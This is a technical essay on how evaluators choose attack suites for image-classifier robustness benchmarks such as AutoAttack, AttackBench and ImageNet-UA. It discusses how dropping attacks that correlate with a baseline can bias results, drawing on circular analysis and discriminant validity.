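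Some of the evidence for the 2019 clusters has this weakness. Kang and colleagues note that another group found an L-infinity-trained model much less robust to L2 after a million PGD steps than it had first appeared. They warn that if this is common, transfer between attacks may be even smaller than their results suggest. Their L1 attack used the Frank–Wolfe search method, and Tramèr and Boneh found that their own L1 attack vastly outperformed Frank–Wolfe on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. In their earlier paper, Kang and colleagues were also unsure that their search had fully solved the Elastic problem, even with extra steps. So before an evaluator drops an attack because it resembles the baseline, it is worth running a stronger version, preferably one that doesn't use gradients, on at least the models that seem to resist the attack best.

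## Rules for choosing the attacks

Once evaluators know how similar the attacks in a pool are, they still have to choose which to include in the suite, and they use at least five rules to do so. Some rules are meant to represent a whole population of attacks, and others to find as many failures as possible or to test what an existing benchmark leaves out, so they can select very different suites from the same pool.

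### Sampling from a list

The most direct way to represent a threat model is to list the attacks it allows and draw some of them at random. If every attack on the list has the same chance of selection, the average accuracy over the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average over the list. For *k* attacks drawn from a list of *N*, where a model's accuracies under the listed attacks have a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error is

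$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{N-k}{N-1}}$$

With 8 attacks drawn at random from a list of 40 and a standard deviation of 20 points across attacks, the standard error of the mean score is 7.07 × 0.906, or 6.4 points. Comparisons between two models are usually more precise, because both face the same attacks and an unusually hard set lowers both scores.

Sampling suits a mean score much better than a worst-case score. Each attack has a 20% chance of being among the eight sampled. If it is the only attack that breaks certain inputs, those inputs will look safe in four samples out of five.

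Writing the list is harder than drawing from it. A norm limit allows infinitely many changes to an image, and there is no natural way to count the procedures that search for them. In practice the list would consist of published attacks, which reflect what researchers found interesting. For *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) collected 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks to test on CIFAR-10. Of these, 42 were for L2, 33 for L-infinity, 21 for L1 and 6 for L0, which caps how many numbers in the image may change. A uniform draw from this collection would pick an L2 attack seven times as often as an L0 attack, only because programmers have written more of them. The evaluator can instead give each attack family a fixed share and sample within it, but must then justify the shares.

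A list also contains only known attacks, so a sample from it can measure only robustness to known attacks. *Position Paper* treats robustness to unforeseen attacks as a different problem from robustness to several known attacks at once.

### Keeping the strongest attack of each kind

Adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness, so it makes sense to group the attacks by kind and keep the one that gives the lowest bound in each group. This requires ranking the attacks fairly, but Cinà and colleagues complain that papers introducing new attacks compare them with older ones on different models, with different code and amounts of computing.

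In AttackBench, every attack gets at most 2,000 passes through the network for each image, counting forward and backward passes. The program records the smallest change with which the attack fooled the model. For each image it also takes the smallest change that any of the attacks found, which gives an imaginary combined attack to serve as the standard. An attack's score on one model, its optimality, is

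$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here ρ is the model's accuracy with no attack, and ε₀ is the smallest distortion size at which the combined attack has broken every image. *A* is the area under the curve of accuracy against distortion size, from 0 to ε₀, and *A*\* is the same area for the combined attack. An attack scores 1 if it matches the combined attack on every image and 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀. The final ranking averages the scores over several models.

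In this invented example the model gets all four images right when nobody attacks it. The entries are the smallest successful changes.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area up to size 3 | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Attack Q | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Combined | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The combined attack breaks the last image at size 3, so ε₀ is 3. The area is the average of the entries, with any entry above 3 counted as 3. P and Q tie at 0.75. An evaluator who keeps only one of them loses a quarter of what the two achieve together, and the ranking doesn't show that they do best on different images.

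The results on real models look similar. The five best L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 scored between 90.8% and 92.9%, at least 7 points below the combined attack. The combined attack only takes the best result for each image, so the gap means that other attacks beat the top-scoring attack on some images. No attack reached 100% under any norm, which Cinà and colleagues take as a reason to combine attacks.

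The ranking also depends on whose code the evaluator runs. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% under L1 on CIFAR-10 with its inventors' code and about 26% with the version in a popular library. The library's version restarts the attack five times by default, which used up the allowed number of passes. Under L2 on ImageNet, the inventors' code scored 36.2%, while the version in another library, which maximises a different loss function by default, scored 95.9%. An evaluator who tried only one version could easily have discarded one of the best attacks.

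Even with a perfect ranking, somebody has to define the kinds of attack. If each norm counts as one kind, a gradient-based attack and a random-search attack compete for the same place, and the random search will usually lose. But it may be the only attack that works on a model that masks its gradients.

### Excluding attacks that overlap

Laugros and colleagues propose adding a corruption to a benchmark only if its overlapping score, their measure of transfer through training, is zero with every corruption already included. They want to prevent what they call an unbalanced benchmark, one whose average result correlates more closely with robustness to some of its corruptions than to others. The same rule can work for choosing attacks.

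Suppose a benchmark's score is the mean over two nearly identical warping attacks, one noise attack and one rotation attack. A defence that gains 20 points against each warping attack raises the mean by 10 points, whereas one that gains 20 points against rotation raises it by 5. A developer trying to raise the score therefore has twice the incentive to work on warping, even if no one intended to reward it more. If the suite had only one warping attack, either defence would raise the mean by 6.7 points.

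The suite depends on the order in which the evaluator considers the attacks. On MNIST, L2 overlaps strongly with L1 and barely with L-infinity (a score of 0.02), while L-infinity and L1 don't overlap. If the evaluator starts with L-infinity and considers L1 next, the suite includes both and excludes L2. Starting with L2 excludes the other two and leaves a suite of one attack. A score of 0.02 is hardly a reason to exclude an attack, so a sensible version of the rule would allow some overlap, though any particular cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary. Laugros and colleagues leave such refinements to later work.

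Giving each weakness equal weight is also a value judgement. Laugros and colleagues say they don't consider resistance to several kinds of blur more valuable than resistance to changes in lighting, but blur resistance might matter more to the maker of a camera for a fast-moving vehicle.

It is possible to balance a mean score without excluding anything, by averaging within each family and then across families. For *F* families, with *k*_f attacks in family *f* and accuracy *a*ⱼ under attack *j*,

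$$M_F = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\left(\frac{1}{k_f}\sum_{j \in f} a_j\right)$$

In the example above, the two warping attacks would together make up a third of the score, and the evaluator would still find out if a model resisted only one of them.

None of this is necessary for a worst-case score, where a duplicate only adds computing time. The no-overlap rule can even do harm there, because two attacks that overlap in training may still break different inputs, and excluding one could leave some failures out of the score.

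### Adding the attack that breaks the most new inputs

For a worst-case score, a more useful measure of an attack is how many inputs it breaks that the attacks already chosen don't. The evaluator runs every candidate on the same model and inputs, chooses the attack that breaks the most, sets those inputs aside and repeats the choice on the remaining inputs. The table shows four invented attacks on ten inputs, labelled a to j. The model gets all ten right with no attack, and × marks an input that an attack breaks.

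| Attack | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j | Total | New after 1 | New after 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | | 7 | – | – |
| 2 | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | | | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | | | | | × | × | × | | × | × | 5 | 2 | – |
| 4 | × | × | × | × | | | | × | | | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The rule picks attack 1, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 30%. Attack 2 is the next strongest, but it succeeds only on inputs that attack 1 already breaks, so the rule skips it. The rule then picks attack 3, which lowers accuracy to 10%, and attack 4, which lowers it to zero. An evaluator who used only the two strongest attacks would have reported 30% accuracy.

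If there is only time for two attacks, though, the best pair is 3 and 4, which together break all ten inputs. The rule misses this pair because it starts with attack 1 and never drops it.

The rule can lose only a limited amount this way. If the best pair breaks ten inputs, at least one of its members breaks five or more, so the rule's first choice also breaks at least five. The best pair would break all of the ten that remain, so one of its members breaks at least half of them, and the rule's second choice adds at least as many. After two choices, the rule has broken at least 7.5 inputs, compared with the best pair's ten. With *k* choices, it breaks at least 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of what the best *k* attacks would break, which is always more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. This bound holds because attacks have diminishing returns, meaning that an attack never adds more to a suite than to a smaller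 part of that suite.

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, turned this into a program, AutoAE, that also takes account of cost. For a suite *S* with success rate *Q*(*S*), the program adds the attack *a* and number of search steps *t* that maximise

$$\frac{Q(S \cup \{(a,t)\}) - Q(S)}{t}$$

Liu and colleagues prove that AutoAE also achieves at least 63% of the best success rate possible with the same total number of steps. The guarantee applies only to the model and inputs on which the program builds the suite. To test whether the suites work on other models, Liu and colleagues built one for L-infinity and one for L2 with two fairly old CIFAR-10 models, then ran the suites on 45 leading defences from RobustBench. For 29 of these defences, the suites produced a lower accuracy than any previously reported.

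The suites transferred well to newer models, but most of the improvements over AutoAttack were tiny. For 19 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences tested under L-infinity, the result was less than 0.2 points below AutoAttack's. The largest drop was 3.3 points, for a defence tested under L2.

Liu and colleagues warn that the program may do badly if the candidates are so similar that none complements the others, or if the model is so weak that good and bad suites do equally well on it. The program can also get stuck, as the rule did with attack 1 in the table, so they suggest allowing it to delete or exchange attacks. Exchanging attack 1 for attack 4 after the second choice would have produced the best pair.

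### AutoAttack and the worst-case score

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put AutoAttack together by hand. Its worst-case score covers four attacks:

- **APGD with the cross-entropy loss** follows the gradient of the loss that developers normally use in training. Its step size starts at twice the distortion limit and halves whenever progress slows, and it then continues from the best point so far.
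- **APGD with the DLR loss** uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed, and tries to push each image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** also uses gradients and nine target classes, but looks for the smallest change that alters the answer instead of the most harmful change within the limit.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

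The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) avoids a failure of cross-entropy that occurs when a classifier's scores are far apart. A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 4. The correct class then has a probability of about 95%, and an attack can use the gradient to find changes that lower it. If the network multiplies all its scores by 100, its answers stay the same, but the probability is so close to 100% that the computer rounds it to exactly 100%. The gradient is then zero, so the attack can't use it to choose a change. For a correctly classified image, DLR is minus the correct class's lead over the runner-up, divided by its lead over the class in third place. This is −3/6 with the original scores and −300/600 after the multiplication, so the loss is unchanged. Croce and Hein found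 a published defence on which almost every gradient was zero for this reason. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD far more effective.

They give two reasons for combining different attacks. Some attacks fail badly on some models, though at least one of the four has always worked. Attacks with similar success rates also often succeed on different inputs. Both patterns appear in the following accuracies for CIFAR-10 defences under L-infinity. The defences come from papers led by Carmon, Pang, Chan, Xiao and Wang.

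| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.7% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Chan | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Wang | 92.8% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |

Pang's defence keeps almost all its accuracy when the attack uses the cross-entropy loss, but has no robustness when it uses the DLR loss. FAB finds no adversarial examples against Xiao's defence, where the random search does best. Against Wang's defence, the four attacks together lower accuracy by almost 2 points more than the best of them does alone, because they break different inputs.

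For Carmon's defence, by contrast, the DLR attack alone gives practically the same result as all four attacks together. The DLR result was within 0.3 points of the combined result for 19 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested with a limit of 8/255. An evaluator who had studied only such models could reasonably have dropped the other three attacks, and would then have overestimated the robustness of Xiao's defence by 14 points.

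Croce and Hein tested 49 models without random components, and AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. Some of the papers had tried to follow the evaluation guidelines of Carlini and colleagues, so Croce and Hein concluded that guidelines weren't enough and that evaluators needed a fixed procedure with nothing to tune. Fixing the suite also prevents anyone from choosing attacks to suit a particular defence. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it finds every failure. AttackBench, a later independent evaluation, ranked one of AutoAttack's components, APGD with several target classes, highest among L-infinity attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

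### Choosing attacks unlike an existing benchmark

An evaluator may also look for attacks that differ from those in an established benchmark, to find out whether progress on that benchmark carries over to anything else. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) did this for common corruptions. Several training methods had greatly improved results on ImageNet-C by adding altered pictures to the training data. Mintun and colleagues suspected that these methods worked partly because the pictures resembled the benchmark's corruptions.

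ImageNet-C-bar contains the 10 corruptions least like those in ImageNet-C, selected from 30 new ones. Two corruptions count as similar if they cause similar average shifts in the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier, measured by running pictures through it with and without each corruption. The severities were adjusted so that an ordinarily trained model would make about as many errors on the new benchmark as on ImageNet-C.

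The table gives error rates for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for seven training methods that alter the pictures. The gains are reductions in error compared with ordinary training.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
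| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method gained less on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian, which adds patches of noise to the training pictures, had matched AugMix on ImageNet-C but lost nearly all of its advantage over ordinary training on the new corruptions. Ordinary training did equally well on both benchmarks, so greater difficulty doesn't explain the losses. Five other models that don't rely mainly on altered pictures didn't get consistently worse either; their errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points.

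This is good evidence that gains on ImageNet-C can shrink on corruptions of a different kind, because Mintun and colleagues fixed their selection procedure before looking at how the training methods performed. They compared corruptions by their effects on an ordinary classifier, not by the scores of the methods under test. If they had picked the corruptions on which AugMix did badly, AugMix would have been guaranteed a bad result.

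Their results don't show how much of a gain survives on a typical new corruption, because they deliberately chose the least similar third of their pool. Corruptions that a network represents very differently can still produce similar rankings of models. Across the eight models in the table, the errors on the two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.89. With so few models the interval is wide, from about 0.5 to 0.98, but even the low end suggests some relation.

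The choice of individual corruptions also made a large difference. Without two of the benchmark's ten corruptions, a checkerboard pattern and a type of noise, AutoAugment's gain would have fallen from 2.0 points to 0.1 and AugMix's from 5.3 to 3.1. The noise is conceptually close to one already in ImageNet-C, and Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that its large measured distance may be a failure of their measure. They suggest treating corruptions like data, with one set for developing methods and a dissimilar set held back for the final test, a role that suits a benchmark deliberately built to be dissimilar.

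### Whether to drop a correlated attack

Much of the reason for dropping correlated attacks is to save compute. With AutoAttack's settings, an image that survives every attack takes 1,900 iterations in total from the three gradient-based attacks, and then 5,000 queries. RobustBench runs each attack only on the images that survived the earlier ones, but this saves the least time on the most robust models, where most images survive.

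Correlated attacks also add little information for each test. If *k* attacks have equally spread scores and an average correlation of *r* with one another, their mean varies across models as much as the mean of

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

uncorrelated attacks would. Eight attacks with an average correlation of 0.8 are equivalent in this sense to about 1.2 uncorrelated ones, and eight with an average correlation of 0.2 to about 3.3. For a mean score, there is also the problem of balance.

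Laugros and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues for the general recommendation to use attacks whose results aren't too closely correlated. Carlini and colleagues give the example of PGD and the Basic Iterative Method, which also search for adversarial examples in similar ways. Other attacks have highly correlated scores even though they search in quite different ways, and dropping one of those is risky.

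In the AutoAttack paper, Croce and Hein report accuracies under both FAB and the DLR attack for 28 CIFAR-10 models tested under L-infinity. Across 26 of them, the correlation between the two accuracies is above 0.99, so the attacks look almost redundant. The other two models are the defences of Chan and Xiao, and including them lowers the correlation to about 0.62. The near-perfect correlation depended as much on which defences existed at the time as on the attacks. A new defence can break it, which matters because a benchmark is mainly used to test new defences.

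The choice of which attack to keep then matters a great deal. Chan's defence has an accuracy of 0.5% under the DLR attack and 58.1% under FAB. The correlation across earlier models doesn't indicate which one to keep, and a real attacker can try both, so an evaluator who reports a worst-case score has good reason to run both. An evaluator who reports a mean can also run both and split a single weight between them.

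## Why dropping baseline-like attacks makes a benchmark look distinct

Saving compute is a good reason to drop an attack that correlates strongly with the baseline, but dropping it also lowers the correlation between the benchmark's score and the baseline. In the toy example with five models, removing one attack lowered that correlation from 0.89 to zero. In a larger suite, the size of the effect depends on how strongly each attack correlates with the baseline and on what else the attacks have in common.

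### The size of the effect

Suppose an evaluator has tested many models and put all the scores under each attack on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let *b* be a model's score under the baseline, and let its score under attack *i* be

$$x_i = r_i\,b + \sqrt{1-r_i^2}\;e_i$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the correlation between scores under attack *i* and baseline scores, and *e*ᵢ is everything that affects scores under attack *i* but not under the baseline. We assume for now that the *e* terms are unrelated to one another. We call them noise for convenience, though they may include real differences between models, such as an unusual resistance to warping.

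For *k* attacks whose correlations with the baseline average *m*, the mean score is

$$S = m\,b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sqrt{1-r_i^2}\;e_i$$

The covariance of *S* with *b* is *m*, and the variance of *S* is the sum of a baseline part and a noise part. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the suite's correlation with the baseline:

$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2 + \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-r_i^2)}}$$

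Averaging scores across attacks cancels much of the noise but keeps the baseline component they share. A suite's average can therefore track the baseline more closely than most of its attacks do.

Suppose eight attacks have correlations with the baseline of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.525 and the noise part is 5.1/64, or 0.080, so *R* is 0.525/√(0.276 + 0.080), or 0.88. If the evaluator drops the first three as redundant, the other five have a mean of 0.32 and a noise part of 4.36/25, or 0.174, so *R* falls to 0.61. The baseline accounts for 78% of the variance in the old score and 37% in the new one, even though each model's score under every attack is the same as before.

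Some of this fall comes from having fewer attacks, because less of the noise cancels. To separate the two causes, one can compute *R* for all 56 ways of dropping three of the eight attacks.

| Attacks dropped | Mean correlation of the rest with the baseline | Correlation of the suite with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| The three least like the baseline | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Any three (average of the 56 ways) | 0.53 | 0.82 |
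| The three most like the baseline | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Removing three attacks at random would produce an average decrease of 0.06. Removing the three most like the baseline produces a decrease of 0.27, the largest for any of the 56 choices.

The formula applies to a mean of standardised scores. Real benchmarks usually average raw accuracies, which gives more weight to attacks where the models' scores vary more. In the toy example, attack B's scores spread twice as widely as attack C's, and standardising both before averaging would have lowered the correlation with A from 0.89 to 0.71. The formula doesn't cover worst-case scores either, since one strong attack can determine almost the whole result.

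### When the remaining attacks share a second cause

The assumption most likely to fail is that the attacks share only the baseline. Fog, Gabor and Snow, for example, formed a separate cluster in the 2019 correlations.

Suppose the last five attacks in the example also have a correlation of 0.6 with a second cause unrelated to the baseline, such as a model's ability to cope with partly hidden objects. Averaging no longer cancels this part of the scores. The average score then has a correlation with the baseline of 0.77 for all eight attacks and 0.43 for the five.

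The five-attack suite looks fairly distinct in both versions of the example, but for different reasons. If the noise is independent, the suite looks distinct largely because it is small. A suite of fifty attacks, with ten at each of the five correlations, would have a correlation of 0.92 with the baseline. With the second cause, the same fifty attacks would reach only 0.47, and adding more attacks would hardly raise the correlation.

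An evaluator can tell these cases apart by checking how well the attacks in the suite correlate with one another. The documentation of psychmeta's *composite_r_scalar*, a function in a statistics package, gives a more general formula that needs only that average correlation, *c*, and the average correlation with the baseline:

$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,c}}$$

For the five attacks, *c* is about 0.10 with independent noise and 0.46 with the second cause. Only the higher value is evidence that the attacks measure a shared ability that the baseline does not.

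### Selecting on noisy correlations

So far we have assumed that the evaluator knows every correlation exactly. In practice the correlations are estimates, and picking the attacks with the lowest estimates favours those whose estimates happen to be too low.

Suppose ten attacks all have a true correlation of 0.7 with the baseline, and an evaluator estimates each correlation from seven models and drops the six attacks with the highest estimates. Under the Fisher transformation, 0.7 becomes 0.867 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5. If the errors are independent, the four lowest estimates lie on average 0.89 standard errors below the true value. Their average is then 0.867 − 0.89 × 0.5, or 0.42, which converts back to a correlation of about 0.40. By the same calculation, the six dropped attacks seem to have a correlation of about 0.82. The evaluator would see a clear division between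 attacks that follow the baseline and attacks that don't, even though all ten follow it equally.

The error carries over to the suite's mean score. If four attacks each have a correlation of 0.40 with the baseline and their noise is independent, their mean score has a correlation of 0.66 with the baseline. With the true value of 0.7 for each attack, that correlation is 0.89.

If the evaluator tested the four selected attacks on new models, the correlations would tend to rise back towards 0.7. The estimates were low because of the particular seven models, and there is no reason to expect errors in the same direction from a new set. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, describes the same pattern in a study of neurons. The researchers find no overall effect of a treatment, so they group the neurons by their activity before it. The neurons that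 started low then seem to become more active, as expected if some of the low readings were due to chance.

Seven fresh models would be a weak check, though. Even with independent errors, the 95% range for the four attacks' new average would be about 0.36 to 0.88, so the average could easily stay low by chance. With 28 fresh models, the range would narrow to 0.59–0.79.

The bias can be smaller than in this example for two reasons. First, the errors are rarely independent, because every correlation uses the same models and the same baseline scores. An error that shifts all ten estimates together doesn't affect which four are lowest. In the simple model with independent noise, the correlation between errors would be roughly 0.25, and the four lowest estimates would average about 0.45 instead of 0.40. Second, the true correlations may differ, so the selection partly reflects real differences.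 If the true correlations vary as much as the errors do, about half the gap between the selected attacks and the whole pool should remain on new models.

This affects how far one can trust the suite that Kang and colleagues recommended in 2019 as a starting point: L1, the L2 version of the JPEG attack, Elastic and Fog. The low correlations that favoured Elastic and Fog came from only seven defences each, so the true values are probably somewhat higher. But the case for Fog also rests on their finding that no model resisted Fog well without training on it. They also kept L1, even though it belongs to the same cluster as the L-infinity baseline.

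### Circular analysis

Neuroscientists call the general mistake circular analysis, which *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) defines as an analysis whose assumptions distort its results. The usual cause is "double dipping", or using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. The selected data will show the tendency that the researchers selected for, even if the data are only noise.

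The demonstration by Kriegeskorte and colleagues used brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In one task they judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to select the voxels (small blocks of brain tissue) that responded differently to any two conditions. After this selection, they split the scans into a training half and a test half, and tried to work out from brain activity which task a person was doing. They succeeded more than 90% of the time. When they replaced the scans with random numbers, the same procedure did about equally well.

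Once the selection no longer used the test data, the results for random numbers and for the task in the real scans fell to chance. The kind of object was still recognisable about 75% of the time, so that effect was real but smaller than it had seemed. An evaluator who chose attacks using every available model and then split the models into halves would make the same mistake, because the test half would already have influenced the choice.

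A strict statistical test at the selection stage doesn't solve the problem. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues made a region equally active under conditions A and B and inactive under D, then selected voxels that were significantly more active under A than under D. The selection found the right region, but it included some voxels at the edge whose readings under A were high by chance. As a result, the region seemed significantly more active under A than under B in 20 of 100 simulations, compared with about 5 for a valid test. Similarly, an attack that truly differs from the baseline can look more different than it is.

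Of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 42% made this mistake at least once, and another 14% gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues didn't conclude that all these papers were wrong, since the distortion may be small and the main claim may not depend on it.

ImageNet-v2 is an example from machine learning. Recht and colleagues built this test set to match ImageNet, selecting photographs partly by how often annotators agreed that a picture showed its label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) repeated the annotation and found that agreement was 5% lower for the new set than for ImageNet, although it had been 2% higher in the original annotations. The selection had favored pictures whose first few annotators happened to be generous. This bias grew with fewer annotations per picture. In a simulation of the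 process, the gap in model accuracy between the original and the copy rose from 12% with ten annotations to 14% with five.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues distinguish this kind of distortion from the selective reporting of accurate results, and robustness benchmarks can suffer from both. The correlation of 0.61 in the eight-attack example was accurate for the five attacks that remained, so testing new models would confirm it without removing the effect of having chosen unusual attacks. The correlation of 0.40 in the ten-attack example was wrong because of noise, and testing new models would tend to correct it.

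### What a low correlation can support

Suppose a paper reports the 0.61, not the 0.88 from the full pool, and concludes that robustness to attacks in general has little to do with robustness to the baseline. The number is accurate, but the argument is circular because the evaluator first removed the attacks for which the conclusion was false.

The same number does support the weaker claim that these five attacks add information the baseline lacks. The baseline leaves 63% of the variance in their mean score unexplained, regardless of how the evaluator chose them. Some of that variance could be measurement error, so the evaluator would still have to show that the scores are repeatable.

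Leaving out the other three attacks can also be sensible if readers will see the new score next to the baseline. The baseline accounts for 81% of the variance in scores under each of the first two attacks and 64% under the third, so including them would mostly repeat what the baseline already shows.

The full suite's correlation of 0.88 with the baseline is good evidence that the baseline predicts average robustness across the pool, but poor evidence that it predicts robustness to any particular attack. Five of the eight attacks follow the baseline only loosely, with correlations of 0.5 or less. The mean score follows it closely because averaging cancels what is particular to each attack, so a model with one severe weakness may still have an ordinary mean.

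These claims are easy to confuse because the same correlation coefficient can accompany any of them. An evaluator can tell readers which claim the number supports by writing "across five attacks that we chose for their difference from the baseline". Without that clause, most readers will assume that the five attacks represent a wider population.

### Discriminant validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they invented tests for new traits. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a new test must not correlate too highly with tests of things it is supposed to differ from. Evidence of this, which they called discriminant validation, is a legitimate reason for evaluators to look for a low correlation with the baseline. If a benchmark is supposed to measure something new but ranks every model as the baseline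 does, there is reason to doubt that it does.

But they also asked for convergent validation, meaning that different ways of measuring the same trait must agree. Their example of failure is a test of social intelligence, which R. L. Thorndike compared with a test of general mental alertness in 1936. Both tests had parts on memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The three social parts correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching part of the alertness test, so there was no sign of a separate social ability.

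The five attacks left in the example have the same problem if their noise is independent. They correlate more with the baseline (0.32 on average) than with one another (0.10), so the scores don't justify describing them as a measure of one new kind of robustness. If they share the second cause, their average correlation with one another is 0.46, and that description becomes more plausible.

Even then, the second cause might be a feature of the method. Campbell and Fiske found that two tests often correlate because they use the same procedure, such as a questionnaire, rather than because they measure related traits. They therefore wanted each trait measured by methods as different as possible. The procedure that attacks share could be gradient-based search, since gradient masking can make their scores agree for a reason that has little to do with fog or warping.

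Campbell and Fiske allowed researchers to discard measures, and thought a table of correlations could show which methods to replace and which concepts to define more sharply. But they wanted the methods to suit the trait as the researcher had defined it. If an evaluator defines the benchmark as a test of attacks without a norm limit, L2 attacks don't belong in it, and a low correlation with L-infinity is a real finding. If the benchmark is meant to cover anything an attacker might try, L2 attacks do belong, and a high correlation with the baseline is no reason to call them bad measures. An evaluator who deletes them until the correlation is low enough guarantees that the benchmark will pass a test it could have failed.

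Campbell and Fiske noticed a mild form of this effect in their own data. In a study of 124 people, participants and their teammates rated the participants on 22 traits. People's ratings of their own assertiveness had a correlation of 0.48 with their teammates' ratings of how talkative they were. That was higher than the correlation between self-ratings and teammates' ratings of the same trait, which was 0.46 for assertiveness and 0.43 for talkativeness. When Campbell and Fiske cut the table to five traits, one for each underlying factor, they kept assertiveness and dropped talkativeness, so the higher correlation between different traits no longer appeared. They acknowledged that the smaller table had "enhanced the appearance of validity", though not necessarily in a misleading way.

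A low correlation also has causes that don't count in a benchmark's favour. Campbell and Fiske warn that unreliable measures distort the comparison. An attack whose results were pure chance would have a correlation near zero with everything else, so a rule that rewarded low correlation would choose it first. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined AI safety tests across dozens of models and found that scores on many of the tests followed the models' general capabilities. It treats a high correlation as a warning but adds that a low one doesn't necessarily indicate anything about a benchmark's quality.

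A benchmark that is distinct from one baseline is also not necessarily distinct from others. Campbell and Fiske write that a researcher can show that a measure has little overlap with measures B and C, but can make "no dependable generalization beyond B and C". For example, a suite that correlates weakly with L-infinity accuracy might still correlate strongly with accuracy on blurred or noisy images.

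### Filling a suite with near-copies

An evaluator can make the opposite mistake by including too many attacks that resemble the baseline. Suppose the evaluator takes the five attacks that had a suite correlation of 0.61 and adds five variants of the baseline, each with a correlation of 0.9 and its own independent noise. The mean score over all ten has a correlation of 0.94 with the baseline. Someone who saw only that figure could conclude that the baseline is sufficient and the other tests waste compute.

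The original five attacks are as informative as before, but each now counts half as much toward the mean score. If a model loses 40 points under one of them, its mean score falls by 8 points in the suite of five and by 4 in the suite of ten. A developer comparing mean scores would be less likely to notice the weakness.

This can happen even if nobody intends to favour the baseline, because researchers have published so many attacks of similar kinds. In AttackBench's collection, 75 of the 102 implementations are L2 or L-infinity attacks. Kang and colleagues found that scores under norm attacks were highly correlated, and warned that testing only with these attacks can therefore give a misleading picture of a model's robustness. An evaluator who averaged results over such a collection would probably find that L-infinity accuracy predicted the average well, and could wrongly infer that it also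 predicts resistance to fog or warping.

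## ImageNet-UA: one benchmark, three attack suites

ImageNet-UA tests image classifiers against "unforeseen attacks", meaning attacks that the classifiers' developers did not prepare for. It is a useful case because its designers changed the attack suite from one version of their paper to the next. The 2023 version also lists ten models' accuracies under each attack and their L-infinity accuracy, so a reader can remove attacks from the suite and recompute its correlation with L-infinity accuracy.

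### What changed between versions

| Attack | August 2019 | Later version with six attacks | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Included | Included | Not in the pool |
| JPEG | Included, with an L2 limit | Included, with an L-infinity limit | Included, with an L-infinity limit |
| Elastic | Included | Included | Included |
| Fog | Included | Included | In the pool, left out |
| Snow and Gabor | Tested, left out | Included | Included |
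| Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel | Not in the pool | Not in the pool | Included |

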